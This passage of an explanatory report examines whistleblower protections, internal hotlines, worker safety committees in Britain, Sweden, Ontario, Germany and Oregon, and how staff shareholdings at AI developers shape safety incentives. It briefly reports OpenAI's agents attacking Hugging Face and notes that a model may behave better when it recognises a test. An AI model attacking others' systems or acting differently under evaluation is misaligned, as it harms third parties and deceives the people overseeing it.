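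### Bringing the facts out

Employees expose a lot of wrongdoing even though the law protects them poorly. Dyck and colleagues found that, among frauds that someone other than the company's own leadership revealed, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors, whom companies pay to examine their accounts, exposed about 10%. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work that outsiders would have to search for.

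Koch and two co-writers point out that OpenAI recently disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Some employees must have known earlier. A stronger whistleblower law might have prompted one of them to write to a regulator, though they may also have expected the company to announce the incidents itself.

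Workers are more willing to report problems when losing their job would hurt less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety after large increases in unemployment benefits. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Unemployment benefits would hardly influence someone with millions in shares, but a guarantee that those shares are safe could work similarly.

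Paying whistleblowers also seems to help expose fraud. In healthcare, where the government is a large customer and the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Suits that courts dismissed or companies settled cheaply were less common in healthcare, so the rewards did not appear to attract many weak claims. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the researchers found no similar pattern in other regulated industries.

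McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which very large rewards for whistleblowers reduce reporting, because they damage communication between managers and staff. This would do serious harm at an AI developer, where most safety problems are fixed after an ordinary conversation. However, the prediction is not based on data from actual companies.

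In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as the main US financial regulators do. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $300,000, much less than many researchers hold in shares. A report that led a company to fix a fault before launch might earn nothing, because there might be no penalty.

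Money is rarely the main motive for whistleblowing. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases seem to have acted partly on moral grounds. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of famous ones, so the sample leaves out people whose warnings led nowhere and employees whose managers listened at once and fixed the problem. Even so, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, and more than 80% had gone outside by their last report.

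### Do internal hotlines prevent trouble?

The evidence on prevention mostly concerns hotlines, which US listed companies have had to offer since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, supplied by the firm that runs their reporting systems. Companies with more reports later paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits.

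The effects were moderate. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators, so employees did not seem to treat the hotline as a first step towards a public complaint.

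A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and companies with weaker governance did use their reporting systems less. The results are therefore better evidence that a heavily used hotline is a good sign than that installing one improves a company's conduct.

More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Workplace safety made up 8.1%, and accounting, the subject that prompted Congress to require hotlines, only 0.7%. A warning about a model's ability to design a toxin would be rare among such reports, and whoever opened it might not understand it. An AI developer would need someone with technical training to read such warnings, and that person should not manage the launch in question.

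### Why AI dangers fit these laws badly

Unlike most frauds, many AI dangers break no law, have not yet happened and leave no documents. Many whistleblower statutes don't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Moberly found that officials demanded great precision from people reporting securities fraud, a crime with a long legal history. Officials might well be stricter with someone who reports that a model has become harder to monitor.

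People can also sincerely disagree about how likely some of the dangers are. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a one in fifty chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen, while the company's experts put the chance at one in ten thousand. If the company deploys the model and nothing happens, the evaluator looks mistaken, even though that was the most likely outcome under both estimates. A court deciding whether the danger was substantial would have no record of past cases to consult, and a regulator could not settle the disagreement by inspecting the company's offices.

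To prove that their concern was reasonable, an employee usually needs test results, transcripts or design details, which are trade secrets. Copying them may be a breach that the company later cites as its reason for firing the employee, but without copies the employee may have only their own memory to offer a lawyer.

Whistleblower cases can also take too long to affect an AI launch. In the 30 cases Beri and Baker collected, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years where they could date it, and most whistleblowers first reported it within a year of finding out. A regulator can still stop a fraud that lasts that long, but Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, had two days before her launch. At the recent pace of major AI releases, five more models would go on sale during a 634-day delay.

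If Ines eventually wins her job back, her team will have moved on to other models or may no longer exist. Reinstatement would still restore her income, and colleagues who see it may be braver next time, but it can't delay the launch, which will have happened two years earlier. The early court orders that SB 53 allows would be faster, but they also concern her job, so the company could reinstate her and release the model on the same day.

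### The channels at AI developers

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

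No frontier developer appears to publish how many reports its channel receives. The companies should have the figures, since their directors now receive the reports. The most useful figures would be how many reports concerned model dangers, how long each took to resolve, and how many of the people who gave their names still worked there a year later. A high number of reports would not necessarily reflect badly on a company, given what Stubben and Welch found.

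Staff surveys would also help, because an unused reporting channel could mean either that employees have no concerns or that they don't trust it. The developers do not appear to publish any. The surveys would need to cover whether staff feel undue pressure, since many of Boeing's certification staff felt it even though nearly all of them knew how to report it.

### Psst and the AI Whistleblower Initiative

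The nonprofit Psst tries to help employees before they resign or go public. It gives confidential legal advice to concerned tech workers, who can contact one of its lawyers through the Signal messaging app, preferably on a personal phone. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also helps people who plan to resign by explaining what they might ask for in exchange for staying, and puts them in touch with people who know how to deal with the press. Psst has also offered a digital "safe" where workers can deposit what they know, so that its lawyers can look for others with the same concern before anyone goes public.

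The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, works only on AI. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential material. This could be valuable for probabilistic risks, because an evaluator can find out whether a test result is alarming before accusing anyone. But experts who cannot see the evidence can only give a general answer. The initiative has also pressed AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

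Some of the advice employees get conflicts with the safest legal course. A written report to a manager helps establish protection under SB 53, but Astral Codex Ten calls complaining internally and then leaking a classic mistake, because the company can easily guess that the same person did both. It adds that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that people agonising over whether to leak will reread it.

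Reporting under one's own name suits someone who wants to keep the job and have a legal claim if the company retaliates, while anonymity suits someone who mainly wants a regulator to know. Having both is difficult because an employee who claims retaliation has to show that the company knew, or at least suspected, who made the report. Anyone who might need a retaliation claim or anonymity should talk to a lawyer before writing the first email.

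### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to worry about broad whistleblower protection. A company can't recover a secret once it is out, and an investigator looking into a leak can't just accept an employee's word that the material was harmless. These are strong reasons not to protect disclosures to reporters, but much weaker reasons not to protect reports to the company's directors or to a regulator that must keep them confidential.

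Whistleblowers are also sometimes wrong. The former investigator whose complaint led to the audit of OSHA's western region made 72 allegations about 15 cases. The auditors found no support for 47, could not determine whether 24 were true and found some merit in one. But the audit also found that the region was seriously behind on its work. Regulators would have missed this if they had rejected the complaint because of its details, but an employer that treated every allegation as proven would have punished innocent people.

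Whistleblower protections can also shield poor work. Stubben and Welch mention the concern that underperforming employees who expect to lose their jobs will make frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. At an AI developer, this could be dangerous if managers kept a careless evaluator because dismissal looked too risky. Under SB 53, a company can still dismiss an evaluator for poor work after a complaint, and honest performance reviews from before the complaint would usually be enough evidence to justify it. A company that had praised the evaluator until the week of the complaint would struggle to justify the dismissal, as it probably should.

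OSHA acknowledges that its backlog of whistleblower cases harms companies defending their decisions as well as workers seeking relief. A company that dismissed someone for good reason may spend two years under suspicion, while its remaining staff wonder whether it is safe to speak up.

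## What powers do worker safety committees have, and do they make work safer?

A whistleblower usually acts alone, often after managers have ignored a warning. Many countries also give workers standing safety representatives. Their job includes raising dangers, and the employer has to answer them. A worker safety committee brings these representatives together, often with an equal number of managers. Individual representatives can also have powers of their own. Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by Arbetsmiljöverket, the country's work environment authority.

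The laws behind worker safety committees protect people from dangers at their workplace, such as falls, fumes, violence and stress. They mostly don't cover dangers that products pose to the public, which limits what safety staff at an AI developer could do with them. But they have been in force for decades, so there is some evidence on whether they work.

### Inspection in Britain

A British union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from among the staff. *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* let them inspect the workplace every three months if they give reasonable written notice. They can inspect sooner after a serious accident or a substantial change in working conditions, such as new machinery. The employer must let them talk to staff in private, and they can copy most of the safety records that the law requires the employer to keep.

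The employer must also consult them "in good time" on changes that could substantially affect safety, including new technology, and give them the information they need to do their job. The employer can withhold some information, including anything whose disclosure would seriously harm the business for reasons unrelated to safety. A company could probably use this exception to withhold a valuable trade secret, even one that mattered for safety.

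Representatives get paid time for their duties and for training, and can complain to a tribunal if the employer refuses it. If two of them ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must set one up within three months. A separate law protects them from dismissal for carrying out their safety duties.

The regulations don't let representatives stop work or block a decision. If managers ignore them, representatives can go to the national inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive, which accepts reports from union representatives about anything that has caused or could cause significant harm. Workplaces without a recognised union come under separate 1996 rules, which give representatives weaker powers and no right to inspect.

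### Stopping work in Sweden

Swedish workplaces with at least five workers must have a safety delegate, whom the local union normally chooses for three years. According to Kjellberg (2019), a sociologist, delegates gained the right to stop dangerous work in 1974. The danger to life or health must be both serious and immediate. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes the procedure:

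1. The delegate tells the employer that the work must stop and why, and keeps a written record.
2. An employer who agrees fixes the problem, and work resumes once the delegate accepts that it is safe. Nobody needs to contact the authority.
3. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects on the same day or the next. It sometimes decides by telephone.
4. The authority either bans the work or lets it resume immediately. Both sides can appeal to a court within three weeks.

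The work stays stopped until the authority decides, so an employer who thinks the delegate is wrong has good reason to call the authority quickly. The delegate isn't liable for any damage the stop causes, according to the law as printed on *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form that the paper workers' union Pappers gives its delegates. Where there is a collective agreement, delegates also have the legal protection of union representatives, according to *Vara skyddsombud* (2011), a handbook from Saco, a confederation of graduate unions.

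Arbetsmiljöverket counts the stops that employers dispute:

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

That is roughly one disputed stop a year for every 860 delegates. The most common reasons in 2025 were threats and violence, followed by problems with the indoor environment. The stops were most common in health and social care, schools and transport. The authority often gets the two sides to agree without an inspection.

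The count leaves out stops that the employer accepted, and it doesn't show how often the authority sided with the delegate, which would be the best test of whether delegates use the power sensibly. Still, it gives no evidence that delegates with this power stop work constantly. They are far more likely to use a slower procedure, asking the authority to order an improvement while work continues. The authority received 469 such requests in 2025.

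Low numbers could also mean that delegates are afraid. In discussion groups that the authority commissioned, union representatives said people turned down the role because they feared falling out with their manager, had insecure jobs or would not get enough time for it.

### A stop on a preschool roof

Daniel Lundblad, a delegate for the Swedish electricians' union, was driving past a preschool in Bollebygd when he saw workers installing solar panels on its roof without harnesses or railings. The roof was 5.5 metres high, and Swedish rules require fall protection for work above two metres. He waved the workers down and phoned their manager to say he was stopping the job. According to Arbetet's *Företaget struntade i skyddsombudet Daniels stopp* (2026), the manager replied that he had thought the roof was flat enough to be safe, but promised to provide protection.

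A few days later Lundblad found the same company working on a school roof with railings on only some sides, and stopped that job too. The next day the manager emailed photographs of proper railings, and Lundblad lifted the second stop.

A couple of weeks later Lundblad drove past the preschool again and saw people on the roof, although he had never lifted the first stop. The union reported the company to the police, and on the same day the manager sent the training certificates and risk assessments that Lundblad had originally asked for. Lundblad answered that the stop still applied, but when he returned the next day, the roof was finished.

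No inspector ruled on the case, because the company neither accepted the stop nor called the authority. This is the union's version, and Arbetet is a labour movement newspaper, but the company's photographs and emails suggest the company knew about the stop. Lundblad, a delegate since 2006, says employers had settled all his earlier stops by fixing the problem.

A dispute at an Ica online grocery warehouse in Brunna did end with a ruling, although the delegates used the slower procedure and never stopped the work. They had complained to managers several times about stress, real-time monitoring of individual workers, and targets so tight that some staff had no time to go to the toilet. A regional delegate who supported them described the meetings as interrogations in which managers demanded to know who had said what. In December 2025 the delegates asked the authority to step in.

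According to Arbetet's *Facket besvikna på Arbetsmiljöverket efter lagrets larm* (2026), inspectors held one meeting in an office at the warehouse and another by video, and closed the case without talking to workers on the warehouse floor. They found that staff could use the toilet during breaks and that monitoring of individuals was outside the authority's powers. They also rejected the demand to review the targets, because Ica already had a system for finding and correcting risks.

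The inspector found the delegates credible when they said that staff felt hounded, but said she could only apply the law. A manager at the authority advised delegates to support such requests with evidence like sick leave figures or staff surveys, and to cite the rule the employer has broken. A harmful workload is harder to document than a physical hazard like a missing railing, and though the advice is sensible, it makes the procedure much harder to use for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

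### Limits on the Swedish power

Lundblad was a regional delegate, someone a union appoints to visit small workplaces. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, calls the arrangement unique and notes that the government pays part of the cost. A regional delegate doesn't depend on the inspected company for pay or promotion, so the company has little power over them.

Regional safety representatives have the right to visit only where there is no safety committee, and employers have used this limit to keep them out. Lund (2026), in *Fler arbetsgivare rundar regionala skyddsombud*, reports union complaints that more companies are refusing visits by pointing to a central committee that covers the whole firm. A court has ruled that such a committee is not a valid reason to refuse.

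In October 2026 Sweden's Labour Court also decided that delegates may not represent individual workers without their consent (Lund 2026, *AD*). Three of the seven judges disagreed. The ruling protects workers' privacy, but delegates will find it harder to pursue a problem that affects only one or two frightened colleagues.

Denmark gives workers less freedom to stop work. Its Labour Court ruled against carpenters who had refused to work on scaffolding they considered unsafe, partly because other companies' staff had kept using it. TEKNIQ's *Nye domme* concludes that such a stoppage is lawful only when the danger is objective and documented, for example by an order from the inspectorate. TEKNIQ is an employers' association, so it has an interest in reading the ruling broadly.

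### Two signatures in Ontario

Ontario, Canada, requires a safety committee at most workplaces with 20 or more workers. At least half of its members must be non-managers chosen by the workers or their union. At least one member from each side must be certified, which requires approved safety training.

Stopping work normally requires two certified members, one representing workers and the other management. Both must find that someone is breaking safety law, that this endangers a worker, and that any delay in fixing it could seriously endanger someone. If they disagree, either can call a government inspector, who investigates and decides in writing. The provincial labour board can allow a single certified member to stop work at an employer that has failed to protect its staff, and any employer can choose to allow this. Individual workers can also refuse a task they believe is dangerous.

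In Ontario, if the management representative disagrees about stopping work, the work can continue until the inspector decides, unless workers refuse to do it. In Sweden, the work stops in the meantime. Ontario's rule reduces mistaken stops but makes it more likely that a danger continues during the dispute. The Swedish rule makes more sense where a mistake could kill someone and a day's delay does little harm.

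### Consent in Germany

German employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement on subjects including working hours, technical systems that can monitor staff, and rules on accidents and health where the law leaves the employer a choice about how to comply.

If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until then the employer may not go ahead alone, and the council can ask a court to stop it. The council can therefore delay a measure and force a compromise, but it can't block the measure forever. Its consent covers the conditions of work, while the company decides what to make and when to sell it, so section 87 gives the council no veto over a product launch.

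Councils can also bring in outside experts at the employer's expense. The employer normally has to agree that an expert is necessary, but since 2021 the law has treated one as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises companies, recommends checking the council's rights early when introducing AI tools.

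An employer can't dismiss council members with ordinary notice during their term or for a year afterwards. Dismissing a member for serious misconduct requires the council's consent, and if the council refuses, the employer must persuade a labour court to override the refusal. The appointed safety specialists described earlier depend on the council for some of their protection.

### American states

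US federal law doesn't require private employers to have a safety committee. A bill in Congress would have required one at every employer with 11 or more workers, but it died in 1994, according to *Safe and Sound* by Watchman (1994), then a labour lawyer for a Senate subcommittee. At that time 12 states required committees at some or all employers. Safety+Health's *Effective safety committees* lists a few more, with very different rules. Alabama requires an employer to form one if any employee asks in writing, while Tennessee requires them only at companies with poor accident records.

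Oregon's law is among the broadest, covering every employer with more than ten workers and smaller ones in dangerous trades. Committees must have equal numbers of managers and workers, and the worker members must be volunteers or elected by their colleagues. Employers pay them their normal wage for meetings and training, and must keep minutes that the state can inspect. The committee arranges workplace inspections and accident investigations, but can't order the employer to do anything.

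The committee requirement is cheap. Pompei (1993), in *Joint Workplace Safety and Health Committees*, estimated that members spent about three hours a month on committee business, which came to about $349 a year per member at the average wage then.

| Place | Who chooses the worker members | Strongest power | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A recognised union | Inspecting the workplace and seeing records | The inspectorate, if it decides to act |
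| Sweden | Usually the local union | One delegate can stop dangerous work | The inspectorate, often within a day |
| Ontario | The workers or their union | Two certified members together can stop work | A government inspector |
| Germany | The staff, by election | The employer needs consent on health and safety rules | A conciliation committee with a neutral chair |
| Oregon | The workers, by volunteering or election | Recommending changes | The committee rules name no one |

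### Do committees reduce injuries?

A committee can prevent accidents by making sure somebody regularly does simple checks. Watchman compares two similar poultry plants in North Carolina. At Equity Meats in Reidsville, a committee of five workers and five managers ran fire drills, looked for locked exits and made sure hydraulic lines were maintained. Imperial Food Products in Hamlet had no committee. In September 1991 a hydraulic line there burst and started a fire. Workers found many of the exits locked or blocked, and 25 people died.

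The comparison shows how a committee might save lives, but it covers only two plants. Equity Meats also had a union contract, which required the committee, and Imperial Food seems to have been unusually reckless. Watchman was arguing for a law to make committees compulsory.

Some of the best-known statistical evidence comes from Britain. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) studied more than 400 manufacturing workplaces in a 1990 national survey. Workplaces with a committee whose worker members were all union appointees had about half the injury rate of workplaces where managers decided on safety without consulting anyone, a difference of about 5.7 injuries per 1,000 employees. Theo Nichols, David Walters and Ali Tasiran (2007) reanalysed the same survey and also found lower injury rates at workplaces where unions appointed some of the safety representatives.

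Both studies compare different workplaces at one point in time, so careful managers may explain both the strong committees and the low injury rates, just as cautious boards may have influenced the results in the study of bank risk officers. The bias can also go the other way. If dangerous workplaces are more likely to form committees, a simple comparison would make committees look useless or even harmful.

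A 2008 study in the journal *New Solutions*, as summarised by Safety+Health, found that organisations whose committees had more hourly workers than managers reported lower rates of injury and illness, as did organisations with a larger share of their staff on committees. This result is only suggestive, because a company confident enough to let workers outnumber managers is probably unusual in other ways too.

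Hangsheng Liu and colleagues (2010) dealt with this problem better by matching companies that joined a Pennsylvania scheme with similar ones that didn't, and following their injury rates over several years. The scheme gives companies a 5% discount on their accident insurance if they have a certified committee. Companies with more injuries were more likely to join. Injury rates at the companies that joined fell no faster than at the others. Rates did fall faster at companies that followed the scheme's rules, especially the requirement to train committee members, but many companies didn't follow them.

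This is fairly strong evidence that a committee that exists mainly on paper does little to improve safety. It is weaker evidence that training works, because companies that train their members may be more careful in general.

Oregon's safety committee rules can easily get too much credit for the state's fall in injuries. Pompei, who ran the state's safety agency, told a federal commission that injuries had fallen by about 10% in Oregon since 1989 while rising by about 11% nationally, and gave the committees part of the credit. But the rules took effect in March 1991, and about two-thirds of the fall in his figures for accepted claims from workers off work with an injury came before then. The rate fell from 3.8 per 100 workers in 1988 to 2.9 in 1990, and then to 2.4 in 1992. Annual deaths fell from 81 to 64 before the rules and to 63 afterwards.

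The law that created the committees also reformed the state's accident insurance, which could have changed how many claims insurers accepted, and a companion budget gave the agency 73 more staff. The committees may have helped, but Oregon's totals don't separate their effect from the effects of these other changes.

### Unions, coal mines and the reporting problem

Injury statistics depend on workers reporting their injuries. A worker who trusts a safety representative may be more likely to report a sprained back, so reported injuries can rise even if the work is no more dangerous. Using a 1998 survey of British workplaces, Paul Fenn and Simon Ashby (2004) found that workplaces with a higher proportion of union members reported more injuries. This could mean that unions form where work is dangerous, that union members report more of their injuries, or both.

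Alison Morantz, a law professor, reduced this problem by concentrating on deaths and traumatic injuries, such as fractures, which are hard to hide. She studied underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010 and found that unionised mines had substantially fewer of both than comparable mines without a union. Her estimates of the reduction in deaths ranged from a little under a third to well over half, depending on the statistical method.

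The same union mines reported more injuries in total, mostly less serious ones. The contrast between the two results is good evidence that reporting differed, so the higher total doesn't show that unions made mines more dangerous. This contrast is also a reason to distrust any study of committees that counts only minor injuries.

Safety committees may be one way unions achieved this in coal mines. The national contract of the miners' union requires a company to withdraw workers from an area if the mine's safety committee finds an imminent danger there and recommends withdrawal. A committee member who uses this power arbitrarily can lose the post. But Morantz's study can't separate the committees' effect from that of other things unions bring, such as higher wages, experienced miners and protection from dismissal. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s found no clear benefit from unions in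 coal mines, so the effect may depend on the period, or better data may be needed to detect it.

Ling Li, Shawn Rohlin and Perry Singleton (2022) followed American factories before and after workers voted on joining a union. Inspections rose before the vote and dropped soon after, mainly because the number of worker complaints changed. Injuries that kept people off work or changed their duties then declined. As with the banks, though, a factory might also have been changing in other ways when its workers organised.

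There is reasonably good evidence that worker representation improves safety when the representatives are backed by a union or by law. The evidence that committees alone improve safety is much weaker, particularly when managers control them.

### What effective committees tend to have

In most of the successful examples, workers elect the committee's members or a union chooses them. Workers are more likely to report a shortcut to a colleague they chose than to one their manager picked. Rick Long of Roseburg Forest Products, an American timber company, told Safety+Health that committee meetings at its plywood division in the late 1990s were mostly shouting matches and sometimes lasted more than four hours. In 1999 the company let hourly workers elect the committee's chairs and gave the chairs control of the agenda. Meetings then took an hour or less.

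Paid time matters because safety work otherwise competes with the person's regular job. Swedish unions say lack of time is one of the main obstacles for delegates, while employers' organisations say most delegates have enough. Sweden's rules on paid time are generous by international standards, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. Training has the most direct evidence, from the Pennsylvania study.

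Safety delegates can't influence a decision if they are told about it only after it is made. *Skyddsombud*, a Swedish brochure, explains that delegates should take part in planning new working methods and reorganisations. Only 13% of employers consult their delegates on larger digital changes, according to *Arbetsmiljöbarometern 2023* (2023), the white-collar union Unionen's survey of its own delegates. Managers might report a higher figure, but 13% is low enough to suggest that many office employers ignore this duty.

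Support from managers helps too. Tim Morse of the University of Connecticut, who co-wrote a 2013 study of effective committees, found that they had visible backing from senior managers and could get money quickly to fix hazards. Depending on this support is also a weakness, because committees are then least effective where managers are hostile.

The main protection in that situation is an inspector workers can call. Federal and state safety officials had never inspected the Hamlet plant before the fire, and workers there believed they would lose their jobs if they complained. But an inspector can only act on a case that somebody brings. Lundblad had the legal power to stop work on the preschool roof, but nobody called the inspectorate, and the company finished the job.

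## How does a firm led by its researchers differ from a factory or a mine?

Stop-work rights and safety committees suit workplaces where the people doing the job can see the danger and would be the ones hurt by it. Daniel Lundblad, the Swedish delegate, could see from the road that the workers on the preschool roof had no harnesses, and only they were likely to fall. At a frontier developer, most of the staff can't see the danger, and most of the people it threatens work somewhere else. The staff also own shares, are hard to replace and often chose the job for the company's mission.

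### Who is hurt, and who can see the danger

A miner who reports gas protects their own life and the lives of the people beside them. An AI researcher faces almost no extra risk from working near a dangerous model, because if it helps someone release a pathogen, the researcher is in about as much danger as anyone else. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote in July 2026 that AI "could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". This danger gives researchers a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than the miner's, because the whole world shares the risk while a few thousand employees share much of the gain.

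Methane is invisible, but a cheap detector can measure it. US rules require underground coal mines to withdraw most workers when methane reaches 1.5% of the air, so nobody has to persuade anyone first that this level is dangerous. No instrument measures the danger of an AI model in a similar way, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Most of a developer's staff never see the test results. An engineer who works on the billing system knows little more about a model's ability to design a toxin than a customer does. If all employees voted on a launch, most of the voters would therefore not have seen the evidence. Only the evaluators are in a position like Lundblad's.

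### Scarce staff who joined for a purpose

AI researchers have more leverage than most workers when they threaten to leave. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, law professor Kate Andrias describes engineers who build generative AI as expensive to hire and train, and difficult to replace.

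Being scarce probably helps safety staff less than it helps the engineers who train the models. A company could still launch on time if it lost its evaluators, but it would have nothing new to sell if it lost its best training engineers. The Brookings author accepts that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others replace those who resign.

People who joined for a mission may also leave when the company abandons it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its aim of benefiting humanity had attracted her (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024 and let the members look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

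The same sense of mission can make staff impatient with safety work. Someone who believes their employer is the most responsible developer has a reason to want it to win, and so to resent anything that slows it down. Few miners believe the world will be safer if their mine produces more coal than competing mines.

### Do the staff run these companies?

In an employee-led firm, skilled staff hold much of the power, whether or not they have votes, because they own part of the firm, are hard to replace or share a mission. None of the large AI developers is close to employee-led if judged by votes alone. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, and Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI.

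Anthropic looks more like a firm led by its researchers. Its seven co-founders, several of them scientists, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Each founder has one vote inside that company, so any four can decide how the whole block votes (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of Anthropic (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.

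Other employees get much less. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a special class of stock for them that carries votes on limited matters and no economic rights. They also hold options and ordinary shares worth about $232 billion at the price of the November 2026 listing, or roughly 15% of the company. All ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so if the staff exercised every option and voted together, they would have about 8% of the total, or somewhat more because some business partners' shares carry no general votes.

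Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither works at Anthropic. Researchers lead the company, but only seven of them, and an evaluator who disagrees with four of those seven has no vote that could change the result.

### What the stock listing did to the staff

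Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. At that price the average employee's holding was worth about $44 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Holdings vary widely because early employees received options when the company was worth far less. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 600 people hold more than $100 million each and that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* notes that these figures estimate the value of the shares, not the cash anyone has received.

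Wealth can make it easier to object, because an evaluator with several million dollars in the bank has much less to fear from a bad performance review. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's next results. OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares without a listing. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, according to Particle's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*.

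Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too soon, have the opposite effect. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had been leaving Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by going. The same concern might keep a researcher who was unhappy about a launch quiet until their next shares vested.

After the first two opportunities to sell, many employees must fix the size, price and date of any share sale well in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. One purpose is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, which should help evaluators. But an evaluator who finds a serious fault can't sell before the public hears of it, which gives them a strong reason to get it fixed and also a reason to hope it never comes out.

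Anthropic's stock market listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so an evaluator who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety might now have a federal claim. Few such complaints succeed, so the practical gain may be small.

### A vote on a six-month delay

The share figures in the illustrative calculation below come from Anthropic's filing, and the rest are assumptions. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, works at a company with Anthropic's finances, and all the staff vote on whether to delay the next model by six months.

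1. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The other $46 billion, divided among 5,300 employees, comes to about $8.7 million each. This leaves out another kind of stock award, so the true average is higher.
2. Assume an even chance that a rival uses the delay to take customers, which would cut the share price by 20%, and an even chance that nothing happens to the price. The expected fall is 10%, which would cost Ines $870,000.
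3. Assume that she would pay $137,000 to remove a 1% chance of her own death. This matches the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024 as the value of preventing one death.

If Ines thought only of herself, she would vote for the delay only if it reduced her own chance of dying by more than the figure in the last column.

| Voter | Shares at risk | Expected loss from the delay | Cut in own risk of death needed to vote yes |
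|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, counting only unvested options | $8.7 million | $870,000 | About 6 percentage points |
| Ines, counting vested options too | $22.5 million | $2.25 million | About 16 percentage points |
| A neighbour with no shares | None | None | Any cut at all |

A delay that made a worldwide catastrophe one percentage point less likely would do the neighbour far more good than harm, but on these numbers Ines would vote against it.

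The numbers probably overstate how selfishly people would vote. Rich people will pay more for their safety, and if Ines would pay five times as much, she would need a cut of only about 1.3 points in the first case. Most people also care about their families and strangers. Some Anthropic employees have promised shares to charity, and the company adds to those gifts. A donor may still worry about how much the charity will get, though.

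Voting according to conscience also costs less, on average, in a large ballot. If 5,300 people voted and each was equally likely to vote either way, Ines would have about a 1 in 90 chance of casting the deciding vote, so voting for a delay would cost her about $9,500 on average. If she alone held a veto, using it would cost her the full $870,000. This is a strong argument for giving the holder of a consent right pay that doesn't depend on the share price.

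Shares can also make staff more careful. Suppose launching on time carried a 30% chance of a scandal that wiped out a third of the company's value. The expected loss from launching would then equal the expected loss from waiting, so Ines's shares would give her no reason to oppose the delay. Staff shareholders therefore have good reason to worry about a fault that would soon embarrass the company, but their shares give them little reason to worry about harm that would arrive years later or that nobody could trace to their employer.

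### Nearly all the staff against the board

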